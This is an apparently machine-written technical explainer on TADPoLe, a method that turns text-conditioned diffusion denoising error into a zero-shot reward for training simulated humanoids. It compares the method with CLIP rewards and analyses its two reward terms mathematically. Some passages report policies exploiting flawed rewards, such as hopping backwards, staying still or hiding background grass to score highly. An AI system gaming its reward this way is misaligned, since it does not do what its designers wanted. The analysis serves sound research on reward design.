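# Text-conditioned diffusion denoising error as a zero-shot reward for reinforcement learning

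## Rewards, rendered frames and diffusion models

A text-conditioned diffusion reward is used to train a simulated robot from a sentence. After each action, the simulator draws a picture of the robot. An image-generating model whose training is finished scores how well the picture fits the sentence, and the robot's controller learns by trial and error to get high scores.

The DeepMind Control Suite, a standard collection of simulated bodies for testing control algorithms, includes a humanoid with 21 joints. *DeepMind Control Suite* (2018) lists standing, walking and running as its three tasks. The suite has no reward for kneeling. In *Text-Aware Diffusion for Policy Learning*, Luo, He and colleagues (2024) made one from the words "a person kneeling" and Stable Diffusion 2.1, a public text-to-image model, using a method they call TADPoLe. Over two million simulated steps, the humanoid learned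 to kneel, at first on all fours and by the end on one knee. Both positions arguably fit the words, so it isn't obvious what in the picture earned the reward.

### Where rewards come from

In reinforcement learning, as Tassa, Tunyasuvunakool and colleagues (2020) define it in *dm_control*, an agent interacts with an environment step by step and tries to learn behaviour that maximises future rewards. At each step the environment is in some state, which for the humanoid means the positions and velocities of its body parts. The agent picks an action, here 21 numbers that drive the joints. The simulator works out the next state, and the agent receives a reward, a single number. The agent's rule for choosing actions is its policy, and training adjusts the policy to raise the expected sum

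r1 + γ·r2 + γ²·r3 + …

where γ, slightly below 1, makes later rewards count for less. Luo and colleagues use 0.99. Nothing else in the procedure carries information about what the designer wanted. If the reward is high for something other than kneeling, the policy learns the other thing.

Designers usually write the reward by hand from quantities inside the simulator. The humanoid's standing reward, according to *Query-Policy Misalignment in Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2023), combines an upright torso, a high head and little use of the joints' motors. Tassa and colleagues provide a function for building such terms, which equals 1 while a quantity is within a chosen range and can fall off smoothly outside it. A kneeling reward of this kind would need new ranges for head height, thigh angle and perhaps knee contact with the floor, and a reward for doing the splits would need another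 set.

The choice of reward terms and weights is fairly arbitrary even for familiar behaviour. *GPU-Accelerated Robotic Simulation for Distributed Reinforcement Learning* (2018) sets out three rewards for making a humanoid run. The version from MuJoCo, a widely used physics simulator, gives 5 for staying alive and weights running speed by 0.25. The version from Roboschool, another simulator, gives 2 for staying alive and weights speed by 1. It also subtracts penalties for electricity use, foot contact and joints at their limits, none of which MuJoCo's version has. People mostly find such numbers by trying them. *Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving* (2021) reports that when other teams were asked how they had arrived at their rewards, all eight that answered described some form of manual trial and error.

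Hand-written rewards can still produce odd behavior. *A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design* (2026) examines HumanoidBench, a newer set of humanoid tasks. Its hand-written rewards for walking and crawling give high scores to hopping while facing backwards or rocking in place. Of 67 policies trained on these two tasks, nine received more than 75% of the available reward, and the two human raters judged all nine unnatural.

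Language models can now write and revise reward code, and according to the same paper their rewards are typically far better than human-written ones. This weakens the argument that image-based rewards save labour, which was stronger when TADPoLe appeared. But reward code still needs access to variables such as joint positions and speeds, whereas an image-based reward needs only a camera.

Luo and colleagues call their reward "zero-shot", meaning that they used no demonstrations of kneeling and trained no reward model on examples of good and bad behaviour. They also kept the diffusion model frozen. The policy itself still had to learn to kneel from scratch. They tuned the reward's two weights by looking at how well the humanoid stood and walked under the benchmark's hand-written rewards, then kept those weights for kneeling.

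### What a diffusion model computes

A diffusion model generates images by removing noise. Ho, Jain and Abbeel (2020), in *Denoising Diffusion Probabilistic Models*, gave the recipe that most later work follows. Take a training image x and draw Gaussian noise e0, an array of independent random numbers with the same shape as the image. Mix them:

z = a·x + b·e0, with a² + b² = 1

The noise level t determines a and b. It runs up to 1000, from an almost clean image to almost pure noise. The image fades unevenly as t rises. With the constants that Ho and colleagues chose, a is already down to about 0.28 at level 500, though later models use other constants. A neural network receives the noisy image z and the level t, and predicts e0. Training minimises the squared difference between e0 and the prediction, called the denoising error, over many images and randomly drawn noise levels.

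Predicting the noise also gives an estimate of the picture, because anyone who has z and an estimate of e0 can solve the equation above for x. At a low noise level, this is easy and only fine texture is uncertain. At a high level, the network has to infer the layout of the whole scene from what it learned in training. The monograph *The Principles of Diffusion Models* (2025) describes generation as gradually refining coarse structure into fine detail. To make a new image, the sampler starts from pure noise and applies the network repeatedly, removing a little noise each time. A reward doesn't require this repetition, so Luo and colleagues add noise to the frame once and compare the predictions from that single step.

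Stable Diffusion works on a compressed version of the image. In *High-Resolution Image Synthesis with Latent Diffusion Models* (2021), the paper behind it, Rombach, Blattmann and colleagues first train an encoder that turns an image into a much smaller array, called a latent, and a decoder that turns the latent back into an image. The encoder drops high-frequency detail that people barely notice. The model then adds and predicts noise in the latents, so x in the equation above stands for the encoded frame, and any detail the encoder drops can't affect the score. TADPoLe uses the encoder (34 million parameters), the noise-predicting network (866 million) and a text encoder (340 million). It doesn't use the decoder, because it doesn't need to turn latents back into images.

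The text encoder converts the prompt into a set of vectors. Cross-attention layers inside the noise-predicting network combine these vectors with the features of the noisy latent at each position, so the prompt can change the prediction differently in different parts of the picture.

The same network can also run without a prompt. Ho and Salimans (2022), in *Classifier-Free Diffusion Guidance*, arranged this by deleting the condition at random during training and putting an empty placeholder in its stead. For one noisy frame there are then three arrays of the same shape:

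- e0, the noise that was really added;
- ec, the conditional prediction, made with the prompt;
- eu, the unconditional prediction, made without it.

Image generators use the last two together. Classifier-free guidance replaces the plain conditional prediction with

eu + s·(ec − eu), where s ≥ 1

in the form that *Implementing and Experimenting with Diffusion Models for Text-to-Image Generation* (2022) gives. Ho and Salimans write the same thing as (1 + w)·ec − w·eu, with s = 1 + w. At s = 1 the formula returns ec. Larger values exaggerate whatever difference the prompt made, and the images follow the prompt more closely but vary less.

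TADPoLe builds most of its reward from the size of the difference between ec and eu, and the rest from how much the prompt reduces the denoising error. Ho and Salimans explain that if both predictions were exact, eu − ec would point in the direction in which the noisy image must change to make the caption more probable. They also note that the predictions come from an unconstrained neural network, so their difference is generally not the gradient of any classifier. Even an exact gradient would give how fast the caption's probability changes, not how high it is. The size of the difference is therefore a sensible reward to try, but the theory does not guarantee that it grows as the frame comes to fit the text.

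### The CLIP reward

Most work on diffusion rewards uses CLIP, a simpler way to score a picture against a sentence, as the comparison. *Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision* (Radford, Kim and colleagues, 2021) introduced CLIP as a pair of networks, one for images and one for text, that each turn their input into a vector. Radford and colleagues trained the pair on 400 million captioned images from the internet so that the vectors of an image and its own caption point in similar directions, while those of mismatched pairs don't. CLIP's similarity score is the cosine of the angle between the two vectors.

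Rocamonde, Montesinos and colleagues (2023), in *Vision-Language Models are Zero-Shot Reward Models for Reinforcement Learning*, took that cosine as the reward:

R = (text vector · image vector) / (length of text vector × length of image vector)

The image is the rendered frame, which is the simulator's picture of the agent after an action. The approach is called VLM-RM. With the largest public CLIP model and the prompt "a humanoid robot kneeling", it trained a humanoid that knelt in 100% of test runs, as judged by one rater, who was also an author. Five of the eight poses tested reached 100%, but standing on one leg and crossing the arms stayed at 0%. Because the older CLIP method can already teach kneeling, that task alone does not justify the added complexity of a diffusion reward. *MVR* (2026), which proposes a video-based reward, still includes VLM-RM among its baselines.

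Diffusion might do better than CLIP because it keeps spatial detail. CLIP condenses the whole frame into one vector before comparing it with the text, whereas a diffusion model makes a prediction at every position of the latent, so a misplaced arm might show up in the error at the arm's location. Experiments are needed to test whether this happens in practice.

Neither model was trained specifically on images from a physics simulator, and the visual difference between those images and the training images, called the domain gap, can make either reward fail. Rocamonde and colleagues found this in MountainCar, a toy problem in which a car must climb a hill. Training on the CLIP reward failed with the default line-drawing style. After they gave the car and the mountain realistic textures, it succeeded in every test run for most settings of their method. Luo and colleagues took a similar precaution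 by adding green grass and a blue sky to their humanoid's environment.

### From 3D objects to policies

The idea of using a frozen diffusion model to judge rendered images comes from computer graphics. *DreamFusion* (Poole, Jain and colleagues, 2022) generated 3D objects from text without a large collection of 3D training data. It started with a random 3D scene, rendered it from random camera angles, added noise to each image and ran a frozen text-to-image model on the result. It then used the model's prediction errors to adjust the scene, a procedure named score distillation sampling. After many rounds, the scene resembled the prompt from every side. An earlier system, Dream Fields, had used CLIP for the same purpose, but Poole and colleagues found that its objects tended to lack realism and accuracy.

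A flat surface with a squirrel painted on it can look just like a solid squirrel from some angles and in some light. The diffusion model scored only pictures, so it could have given the flat version a high score. To prevent this, Poole and colleagues rendered some views in plain white, so that only real shape could produce the right shading.

*Text-Aware Diffusion Policies*, a 2023 workshop paper, applied the approach to agents. It treats an agent in a simulator as a "trainable video renderer". The policy chooses actions and the simulator draws a frame after each one, so the frames form a video. Training the policy to match a sentence is then an indirect form of text-to-video generation. Luo and colleagues at Brown University presented the developed version, TADPoLe, at the NeurIPS conference in 2024.

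*DreamFusion*, which generates 3D objects, passes the diffusion model's corrections back through the renderer, so the scene gets a detailed correction for every pixel. TADPoLe, which trains agents, reduces the model's predictions to one number per frame, and reinforcement learning has to discover which actions raise it. The simulator's physics keeps the video continuous in time, much as the 3D renderer keeps different views of an object consistent. The humanoid therefore can't float into a kneeling position, even if a frame that shows it kneeling might earn a high reward.

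### What a reward might track

Several properties of the scene could produce a high score for "a person kneeling", and these properties no longer occur together in harder tasks.

Appearance covers what is visible in the frame, such as a human-like figure, its colours, the grass and the camera angle. A policy can earn reward for appearance without doing anything, which Luo and colleagues list among the method's limitations. For some prompts the agent may stay still, because the score reflects the noun in the prompt but not the other words.

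A pose is the arrangement of the body in a single frame, so poses such as kneeling and the splits are natural tasks for a model trained on still images.

A single image of a humanoid in a mid-stride pose doesn't show its speed or whether it is walking forwards, walking backwards or holding still on one leg. Luo and colleagues therefore also built Video-TADPoLe, which uses a text-to-video model to score short sequences of frames.

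Whether an agent has completed its goal depends on the simulator's state, such as whether a drawer is closed or a button is pressed all the way down. For kneeling, this is nearly the same as having the right pose, but for other tasks a rendered frame may not show whether the agent has succeeded. In *A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design*, two people watched videos of trained agents and rated whether each had done its task. Their ratings correlated with the benchmark's own score at 0.78 on Meta-World, a set of robot-arm tasks, but at only 0.26 on HumanoidBench, where success depends on things like the forward speed of a clumsy gait. These figures are rough because there were only two raters, but they suggest that on some tasks even a careful human viewer's ratings would make a poor reward.

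## Matching captions to an image by denoising error

TADPoLe's use of the denoising error comes from work on image classification. Li, Prabhudesai and colleagues (*Your Diffusion Model is Secretly a Zero-Shot Classifier*, 2023) and Clark and Jaini (*Text-to-Image Diffusion Models are Zero-Shot Classifiers*, 2023) used text-to-image models as classifiers without further training. They wrote each possible label as a caption, such as "a photo of a Samoyed", added noise to the image, and had the model predict that noise once with each caption. They then chose the label whose caption gave the lowest denoising error. The intuition is that a correct caption gives the model information about what the noise has covered up, which improves its prediction.

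### Why the lowest error wins

A classifier needs the probability of each caption c given the image x. Bayes' theorem gives

p(c | x) = p(x | c)·p(c) / p(x)

Here p(x | c) is the likelihood, the probability density of image x under caption c. The prior p(c) is the caption's probability before anyone looks at the image. The term p(x) is the same for every caption, so it doesn't affect the ranking. If all captions also have the same prior, the caption with the highest likelihood ranks first.

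A diffusion model can't compute this likelihood directly. Many different chains of noisy versions can end in the same image, and the exact likelihood is an integral over all of them. Diffusion training gets around this with a lower bound. Write h for the whole chain of noisy versions and q(h | x) for the known process that produces them by adding noise to x. Then

log p(x | c) = log E[p(x, h | c) / q(h | x)] ≥ E[log (p(x, h | c) / q(h | x))]

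where E is the average over chains drawn from q. The inequality holds because the logarithm of an average is never smaller than the average of the logarithms.

The right-hand side splits into one term per noise level. Each term compares two Gaussian distributions over the slightly cleaner image, one worked out with knowledge of x and one that the network predicts from the noisy image and the caption. When both have the same fixed spread, the mismatch depends only on the squared distance between their centres, and those differ only through the noise prediction. This leaves

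log p(x | c) ≥ C − E[sum over t of w(t)·‖e0 − ec‖²]

apart from a small term for the last denoising step, which Li and colleagues drop. As before, e0 is the true noise and ec the prediction made with the caption. The constant C doesn't depend on the caption, and w(t) is a fixed weight for each noise level. A lower weighted error therefore means a higher bound. For Stable Diffusion, the bound concerns the latent.

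The likelihood argument motivates the rule but doesn't prove it, because a higher bound doesn't guarantee a higher likelihood. The bound could be tighter for one caption than for another. The case for using the rule is therefore mostly that it works in practice. Li and colleagues also set every w(t) to 1, which matches how people usually train these models but no longer gives the true bound. In their test on DiT, a diffusion model trained on ImageNet (photos in 1,000 categories) that takes a class label instead of a caption, equal weights gave 77.5% accuracy and the exact bound gave 71.6%.

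### The algorithm and how to make it affordable

For one image and a list of captions, Li and colleagues proceed as follows:

1. Draw a noise level t between 1 and 1000 and a noise array e0, and mix them with the image to get z.
2. Run the network on z once per caption and record each squared error ‖e0 − ec‖².
3. Repeat with new draws of t and e0, and average the errors for each caption.
4. Return the caption with the lowest average.

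Every caption gets the same noisy image in step 2, and the method depends on this. Li and colleagues plotted the error for a photo of a Great Pyrenees dog under the captions "Great Pyrenees" and "Samoyed". Even with the caption fixed, the error varied wildly from one noise array to the next, while the difference between the two captions was much steadier. If A and B are the errors under two captions, then

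Var(A − B) = Var(A) + Var(B) − 2·Cov(A, B)

With shared noise, A and B rise and fall together, so the last term cancels most of the variance. Even thousands of draws would not distinguish the classes reliably if each caption had its own noise. On CIFAR-100, a set of tiny photos in 100 classes, Clark and Jaini found that sharing noise cut the number of draws needed by a factor of roughly 100. A reward that compares ec with the unconditional prediction eu gets the same benefit if both come from the same noisy frame.

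Dropping poor captions early also reduces computation. On Pets, a dataset of 37 cat and dog breeds, Li and colleagues measure the error for every breed 25 times, keep the five breeds with the lowest error, and measure those another 225 times. This takes about 2,000 runs of the network, compared with 9,250 if every breed were measured 250 times. Clark and Jaini instead apply a paired t-test after at least 20 measurements and drop any class that is significantly worse than the current leader, which reduced computation by a further factor of eight to ten.

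Accuracy also depends on the choice of noise levels. When Li and colleagues used a single level on Pets, accuracy peaked around level 500, presumably because at low levels the picture is still visible and the caption adds little, while at high levels hardly any of the picture is left to compare with the caption. But when they used many draws, concentrating them near 500 gave lower accuracy than spacing them evenly over the whole range.

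Clark and Jaini weighted the noise levels unequally. They score the squared error in the predicted image, while Li and colleagues use the predicted noise. Clark and Jaini then multiply this error by exp(−7t), with t running from 0 to 1, so the factor is 1 for a clean image, 0.03 halfway and 0.001 for pure noise. In terms of noise error, however, the lowest levels count for less than the middle ones. Because z = a·x + b·e0, the squared image error equals (b/a)² times the squared noise error, and that ratio is close to 0 for an almost clean image and about 12 at level 500 with the constants of Ho and colleagues. Applying exp(−7t) directly to a noise-error reward would give a very different weighting, in which the lowest levels count most.

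The formula came from fitting weights to labelled CIFAR-100 images and then picking a simple curve of similar shape. It worked on the other datasets without refitting.

### How well it classified, and at what cost

The two 2023 papers compared their classifiers with different versions of CLIP. These are some of the accuracies, in percent:

| Paper | Model | CIFAR-10 | Pets | ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|---|
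| Li and colleagues | Stable Diffusion 2.0 | 88.5 | 87.3 | 61.4 |
| | CLIP ResNet-50 (small) | 75.6 | 85.4 | 58.2 |
| | OpenCLIP ViT-H/14 (large) | 97.3 | 94.6 | 76.8 |
| Clark and Jaini | Imagen (Google's text-to-image model) | 96.6 | 66.5 | 62.7 |
| | Stable Diffusion 1.4 | 72.1 | 72.5 | 61.9 |
| | CLIP ViT-L/14 (large) | 94.7 | 89.9 | 75.1 |

Stable Diffusion beat the small CLIP model on these three datasets but lost clearly to the large CLIP models. The figures from Li and colleagues are slightly inflated because they chose between squared and absolute error separately for each dataset. With squared error throughout, accuracy drops to 84.4% on CIFAR-10 and 86.3% on Pets.

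The scoring details seem to matter a great deal. Li and colleagues also ran Stable Diffusion 1.4, the version Clark and Jaini used, and got 87.4% on Pets, compared with Clark and Jaini's 72.5%. The teams used different noise-level weights, elimination rules and numbers of test images, and neither team isolated the cause.

Stable Diffusion 2.1, which TADPoLe uses, was less accurate than the older 2.0 on almost every dataset, scoring 58.4% rather than 61.4% on ImageNet, for example. One guess from Li and colleagues is that a looser content filter let many more pictures of people into the training data, at the expense of objects. If so, the change might do little harm to a reward for a humanoid, but nobody has shown this.

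Unfamiliar images were less of a problem than one might expect. Over 99% of the Pets photos would have failed the filters for Stable Diffusion's training data, mostly because they are too small. But when Clark and Jaini shrank ImageNet photos to 64 by 64 pixels, Stable Diffusion's accuracy fell from 61.9% to 34.6%. Rendering simulator frames at a higher resolution would avoid this part of the domain gap.

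The method is more seriously limited on two cat breeds, the Birman and the Ragdoll. Stable Diffusion reconstructed a Birman almost identically under either name, and the classifier was right only 45% of the time on the pair. Further training on 175 pictures of the two breeds raised its accuracy to 85%. By the same logic, a model that draws kneeling and squatting the same way would give a poor reward for either.

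The method was slow, taking 18 seconds to classify one Pets image on an RTX 3090 graphics card and, even with early elimination, about 1,000 seconds for one ImageNet image. When a small CLIP model first selected the 20 most likely classes, the ImageNet time fell to 150 seconds and accuracy rose slightly, to 62.6%.

### Faster classifiers since 2023

Much of the later speed-up comes from handling long lists of classes more efficiently. *Just Leaf It* (2024) rules out groups of related ImageNet classes at once. With Stable Diffusion 2.0, it cut the running time by nearly 40%, and accuracy went from 64.90% to 65.16%. A reward uses only one prompt, so ruling out classes does not make it faster to compute.

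The largest gains come from replacing the diffusion model with an autoregressive one, which predicts an image piece by piece and gives its likelihood in a single pass, without averaging over noise. In *Your VAR Model is Secretly an Efficient and Explainable Generative Classifier*, Chen, Inouye and Gao (2025) came within one percentage point of a diffusion classifier's accuracy on a 100-class version of ImageNet, using 89 times less computation. In *Revisiting Autoregressive Models for Generative Image Classification*, Sudakov, Babenko and Baranchuk (2026) averaged over 20 random orders of the pieces and reached 81.3% accuracy on full ImageNet, compared with 77.2% for the best diffusion model in their comparison and 82.7% for DINOv2, a leading image-recognition model. Their method was up to 25 times faster than diffusion. But these models take a label from a fixed list of classes, so they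 can't score "a person kneeling" unless someone trains a version on captions.

For models that do take text, Wang and Chen (2025), in *Noise Matters*, learned the noise from a few labelled images instead of drawing it at random. They argue that good noise should destroy exactly the part of the image that separates the classes, which is the overall shape for cars and aeroplanes and the fine texture for banded and dotted surfaces. Averaged over eight datasets, noise learned from two labelled images per class beat averaging over five random draws. They also found that the errors for all classes were so close together that they had to rescale them before the training would work. This matters for a reward, where the useful signal is also a small difference between large errors.

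A compressed diffusion model may be poor at evaluating images even if it still generates good ones. In *BiGain*, Liu, Tang and colleagues (2026) tested a standard compression method that merges similar patches inside Stable Diffusion 2.0. At the most aggressive setting, the usual measure of image quality worsened only from 17.64 to 18.42, but ImageNet accuracy fell from 57.05% to 37.35%. Their own method, which avoids merging patches with edges and texture, kept accuracy at 44.50%.

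*Representation Learning in Diffusion and Flow-based Model* (2026), a survey, still lists the need for repeated evaluations for every candidate class as a drawback of the approach. It also describes a variant that uses the model's attention maps to weight errors on the main object more heavily.

### Comparing images instead of captions

A classifier keeps the image fixed and compares captions. With a reward it is the other way round: the prompt stays "a person kneeling" for the whole of training, and the policy learns which frames score higher than others. Bayes' theorem shows why this matters. For a single image, p(x) was the same for every caption and dropped out. Between two frames it differs. Taking logarithms and rearranging gives

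log p(c | x) − log p(c) = log p(x | c) − log p(x)

With one caption, log p(c) is constant, so we should rank the frames by the right-hand side. The raw conditional error is a proxy for log p(x | c) alone, so it favours images that are easy to denoise, whatever the caption.

Krojer, Poole-Dayan and colleagues (2023), in *Are Diffusion Models Vision-And-Language Reasoners?*, ran into this when they used Stable Diffusion to find the image that fits a caption. Picking the image with the lowest error did no better than guessing. They then subtracted the error that the model makes on the same image without any text, which amounts to scoring each image by

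E[‖e0 − eu‖² − ‖e0 − ec‖²]

The denoising error without the caption minus the error with it measures how much the caption helps. TADPoLe's reconstruction term is based on the same idea. The error with the caption stands in for log p(x | c), and the error without it stands in for log p(x). Both are only bounds, or reweighted versions of bounds, and the difference between two lower bounds need not bound the difference between the log-likelihoods, so the justification for this measure, as with the classifier, is empirical.

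An example with invented numbers shows what goes wrong. Frame A shows a humanoid kneeling in thick grass, which is hard to denoise because of all the blades. Frame B shows it standing against a plain sky, which is easy. The average errors are:

| Text given to the model | Frame A (kneeling, grass) | Frame B (standing, sky) |
|---|---|---|
| none | 0.240 | 0.151 |
| "a person kneeling" | 0.222 | 0.149 |
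| "a person standing" | 0.238 | 0.139 |

The raw error classifies both frames correctly. Frame A has a lower error with "kneeling" (0.222) than with "standing" (0.238), and frame B has a lower error with "standing" (0.139) than with "kneeling" (0.149). But a reward for kneeling compares the "kneeling" errors of the two frames, and the standing frame has the lower one (0.149 against 0.222). A policy trained on this reward would learn to get the grass out of view. After the subtraction, frame A scores 0.240 − 0.222 = 0.018 and frame B scores 0.151 − 0.149 = 0.002, so the kneeling frame gets the higher reward.

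Krojer and colleagues show a real case of the same pattern with two similar photos from Flickr30K, a collection of captioned pictures of everyday scenes. The wrong photo had the lower denoising error when the model was given the caption, but the caption reduced the error more for the right photo.

Over whole datasets, the subtraction made a large difference. The accuracies below are in percent. The CLIP column is for a large ResNet version.

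| Task | Guessing | Raw error | After subtraction | CLIP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flickr30K, ten similar photos | 10 | 11.1 | 61.5 | 71.9 |
| Two photos that differ in the verb | 50 | 50.6 | 77.3 | 82.2 |
| Ten very similar still images | 10 | 8.9 | 42.5 | 51.6 |
| Ten very similar video frames | 10 | 9.0 | 21.1 | 23.5 |

The verb task, with pairs such as a person standing and a person sitting at a window, is the closest of these to a pose reward. Both models do badly on the video frames, which are closer to what a policy produces from one step to the next.

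CLIP did better than Stable Diffusion on every task in the paper that involved choosing an image. The Flickr30K comparison may understate its lead, because Krojer and colleagues used CLIP to select the similar photos, which makes them especially hard for CLIP to tell apart. Stable Diffusion matched or beat CLIP at choosing a caption for one image on several datasets, including some with tricky wording. Subtracting the error without text has no effect on that task, because that error is the same for every caption. A reward compares images for a fixed caption, so diffusion's best classification results come from a different task. This is a reason for doubt about using diffusion in place of CLIP, although Flickr photos differ from one another far more than frames from a single simulator, which share a camera and a background.

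Stable Diffusion XL, a newer and better image generator than Stable Diffusion 2.1, did worse than 2.1 on all but three subtasks, though Krojer and colleagues expected it to do better. It also often gave two images the same top score. They couldn't explain this, but suggest that generating an image from scratch and using text to denoise a partly noised one may be separate abilities.

The results in the table used 250 draws of noise per image. With ten draws, accuracy fell from 61.5% to 46.1% on Flickr30K and from 77.3% to 71.2% on the verb pairs. Even ten draws per frame are hardly practical for reinforcement learning. Scoring two million frames with 250 draws each, with and without the prompt, would require a billion runs of the network. Using one draw per frame, as TADPoLe does, reduces this to four million, but the policy has to learn from a much noisier score.

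## Turning the denoising error into a reward

TADPoLe's reward has two terms. The reconstruction term is the subtraction that Krojer and colleagues used to compare images. The alignment term is weighted more heavily and does not use the true noise, and it is much less clear what it measures.

### The reward for one frame

After each action, Luo and colleagues compute the reward in six steps:

1. Render the frame that the action led to, and encode it as a latent x.
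2. Draw a noise level t and a fresh noise array e0, and mix them with x to get z = a·x + b·e0.
3. Run the network on z with the prompt to get ec, and without the prompt to get eu.
4. Compute the alignment term, align = ‖ec − eu‖².
5. Compute the reconstruction term, rec = ‖eu − e0‖² − ‖ec − e0‖².
6. Return the reward, symlog(w1·align) + symlog(w2·rec).

The method samples new noise each time it computes the reward, so the same frame gets a different reward on every visit. Luo and colleagues list this as one of the method's limitations because two training runs with the same prompt can end in different behaviour.

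The symlog function comes from *Mastering Diverse Domains through World Models* (2023), a paper on a general-purpose reinforcement learning algorithm:

symlog(v) = sign(v)·ln(|v| + 1)

Symlog barely changes values near zero (symlog(0.1) is 0.095) but compresses large values heavily (symlog(10) is 2.4 and symlog(100) is 4.6). Unlike an ordinary logarithm, it also accepts negative numbers and keeps their sign. This matters for the reconstruction term, which is negative whenever the prompt makes the noise prediction worse.

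Luo and colleagues set w1 to 2000 and w2 to 200, which keeps the reward roughly between 0 and 1. The weights are this large because the raw differences are small. The alignment term is a mean squared error over the entries of the latent, and it only has to reach (e − 1)/2000, or about 0.0009, to produce a reward of 1 by itself. At that value, the two predictions differ by about 0.03 per entry, while the noise being predicted has a standard deviation of 1.

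Suppose that a frame has align = 0.0004 and rec = 0.0003 (invented but plausible values). The reward is symlog(0.8) + symlog(0.06) = 0.59 + 0.06 = 0.65. If the prompt had made the prediction worse by the same amount, so that rec = −0.0003, the reward would still be 0.53. Halving align would lower the reward about twice as much as that change of sign. The reward therefore comes mostly from the alignment term. Luo and colleagues tried a few other weightings, which did worse.

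Luo and colleagues also compared symlog with four alternatives, including no transformation, and scored the trained policies by the benchmark's hand-written reward, averaged over three runs. For "a person standing", the choice made little difference, with symlog scoring 267 and the others between 237 and 257. For "a person walking", with the video version of the method, symlog scored 226, the next best option 135, and the untransformed reward under 5. The comparison favours symlog somewhat, because they chose the weights using symlog and did not retune them for the alternatives.

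### Why a fitting frame might score higher

Luo and colleagues offer a hypothesis for why the alignment term should work at a well-chosen noise level. Without a prompt, the prediction only has to move the noisy frame towards some plausible clean image, so the smallest edit will do. If the prompt matches something still visible in the noise, the conditional prediction has to move the frame towards one specific kind of picture. They expect this "extra work" to push ec away from eu. If nothing in the frame matches the prompt, they expect the network to have trouble finding features to work on, and the two predictions to stay close together.

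The reconstruction term is intended to measure how natural a frame looks. If the network recovers the exact noise, it has also recovered the frame, which suggests that the frame resembles the images the network was trained on. The error with the prompt, ‖ec − e0‖², should therefore be small, and smaller than the error without the prompt.

"Naturalness" seems the wrong name for the result, because the subtraction cancels whatever makes a frame easy or hard to denoise in general, including much of its naturalness. For example, a humanoid with an oddly rendered torso may raise both errors equally and leave the reconstruction term unchanged. The conditional error alone might measure how natural a frame looks for its caption.

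### The alignment term measures pull

There is a more exact way to read the alignment term. For an ideal denoiser, the predicted noise gives the gradient of the log-density of noisy images:

eu = −b·∇log p(z) and ec = −b·∇log p(z | c)

The gradient ∇ is taken with respect to z. It points in the direction in which the log-density rises fastest, and its length is the steepness of the rise. Bayes' theorem for the noisy image gives

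log p(c | z) = log p(z | c) + log p(c) − log p(z)

The middle term doesn't depend on z, so its gradient is zero. Substituting the two predictions leaves

∇log p(c | z) = −(ec − eu)/b

and therefore

align = b²·‖∇log p(c | z)‖²

The quantity p(c | z) is the probability of the caption given the noisy image. Ho and Salimans call it an implicit classifier, since nobody trained it as a classifier. People still use the derivation to steer image generators, for instance in *Adversarial Flow Models* (2025). But Ho and Salimans cite earlier work in which classifiers derived from generative models through Bayes' theorem performed worse than directly trained ones, even when the generative model had exactly the right form.

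So the alignment term is the squared steepness of the implicit classifier. It measures how hard the prompt pulls on the noisy frame. Fit is the height of log p(c | z), and steepness and height can easily move in opposite directions. Take the simplest classifier there is, a logistic one:

p = 1/(1 + exp(−u))

where the score u rises at a constant rate g in one direction. The gradient of log p then has length (1 − p)·g. For a frame that almost certainly doesn't fit (p = 0.01) the length is 0.99·g, and for one that almost certainly does (p = 0.99) it is 0.01·g. After squaring, the misfit gets an alignment term nearly 10,000 times larger.

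That example is extreme, and a real implicit classifier may never flatten out like this. People could describe the same image in many ways, so the probability of one exact caption is low even when it describes the image perfectly. But the derivation doesn't imply that the pull gets stronger as the image fits the caption better.

A comparison with 3D generation makes the problem clearer. *Text-to-3D with Classifier Score Distillation* (Yu, Guo and colleagues, 2023) generates 3D objects from text using only the same difference, ec − eu, which it interprets as the direction in which a rendered image should change to fit the text better. This kind of optimisation settles when the updates to the scene average to zero. TADPoLe instead rewards the policy for increasing the length of the same vector.

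Researchers studying memorisation also use the length of ec − eu to measure how strongly a prompt steers generation. Image generators sometimes reproduce a training image almost exactly when given its caption. In *Detecting, Explaining, and Mitigating Memorization in Diffusion Models*, Wen, Liu and colleagues (2024) detected such captions by the length of ec − eu, averaged over sampling steps. They tested 500 memorised prompts for Stable Diffusion 1 and 2,000 others. Using only the first sampling step of a single generation, a memorised prompt had a higher value than an ordinary one 96% of the time. The input at that step is pure noise, with no picture yet for the prompt to fit, so the signal can only come from how strongly the prompt steers. *How Diffusion Models Memorize* (2025) later gave a theoretical account in which the same length determines how far a guided sampling step departs from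 an unguided one.

In reinforcement learning the prompt stays the same throughout training, so the effect of a strong or weak prompt is partly to shift or stretch the whole reward. Rewards for different prompts therefore aren't comparable. If one policy earns a reward of 0.8 and another earns 0.5 on a different prompt, that is little evidence that the first follows its prompt better.

### How the two terms are related

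The terms look quite different, but a line of algebra connects them. Since eu − e0 = (ec − e0) − (ec − eu), expanding the square gives

‖eu − e0‖² = ‖ec − e0‖² − 2(ec − eu)·(ec − e0) + ‖ec − eu‖²

and moving ‖ec − e0‖² to the left-hand side gives

rec = align − 2(ec − eu)·(ec − e0)

The dot product compares the change that the prompt made with the error that remains after it. Single numbers make this easier to see. Let eu = 0 and ec = 1, so that align = 1 whatever the true noise is:

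| True noise e0 | What the prompt did | align | rec |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | moved a correct prediction away from the truth | 1 | −1 |
| 0.5 | overshot, and left the error the same size | 1 | 0 |
| 1 | moved the prediction exactly onto the truth | 1 | 1 |
| 3 | moved it the right way, but not far enough | 1 | 5 |

The alignment term gives full credit in all four cases, including the first, where the prompt only made the prediction worse. The reconstruction term is the only one that uses the true noise, so it is needed to determine whether the prompt helped or hurt.

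*Interpretable Diffusion via Information Decomposition* (Kong, Liu et al., 2023) shows that the two terms have the same average if the frames come from the distribution of images under the prompt and the conditional denoiser is ideal. Under these conditions, the denoiser's remaining error, ec − e0, is uncorrelated with anything computable from the noisy image and the prompt, because one could use any such correlation to improve the denoiser. The change ec − eu is computable from those inputs, so its dot product with ec − e0 averages to zero, and so does the difference between the terms.

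Kong and colleagues also sum each term over all noise levels, with suitable weights. For ideal denoisers, the summed reconstruction term is exactly log p(x | c) − log p(x), the log-likelihood ratio that the previous section could only approximate with bounds. Its average over matching images and captions is their mutual information, the average amount of information a caption gives about its image. The summed alignment term has the same average, so it is also a valid way to divide the mutual information among individual images.

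For a single image, though, the summed alignment term isn't the log-likelihood ratio. It also can't be negative, whereas the reconstruction term is negative when the caption makes the image less likely. Having no negative values is a serious drawback for a reward, because a frame that contradicts the prompt should score below one unrelated to it.

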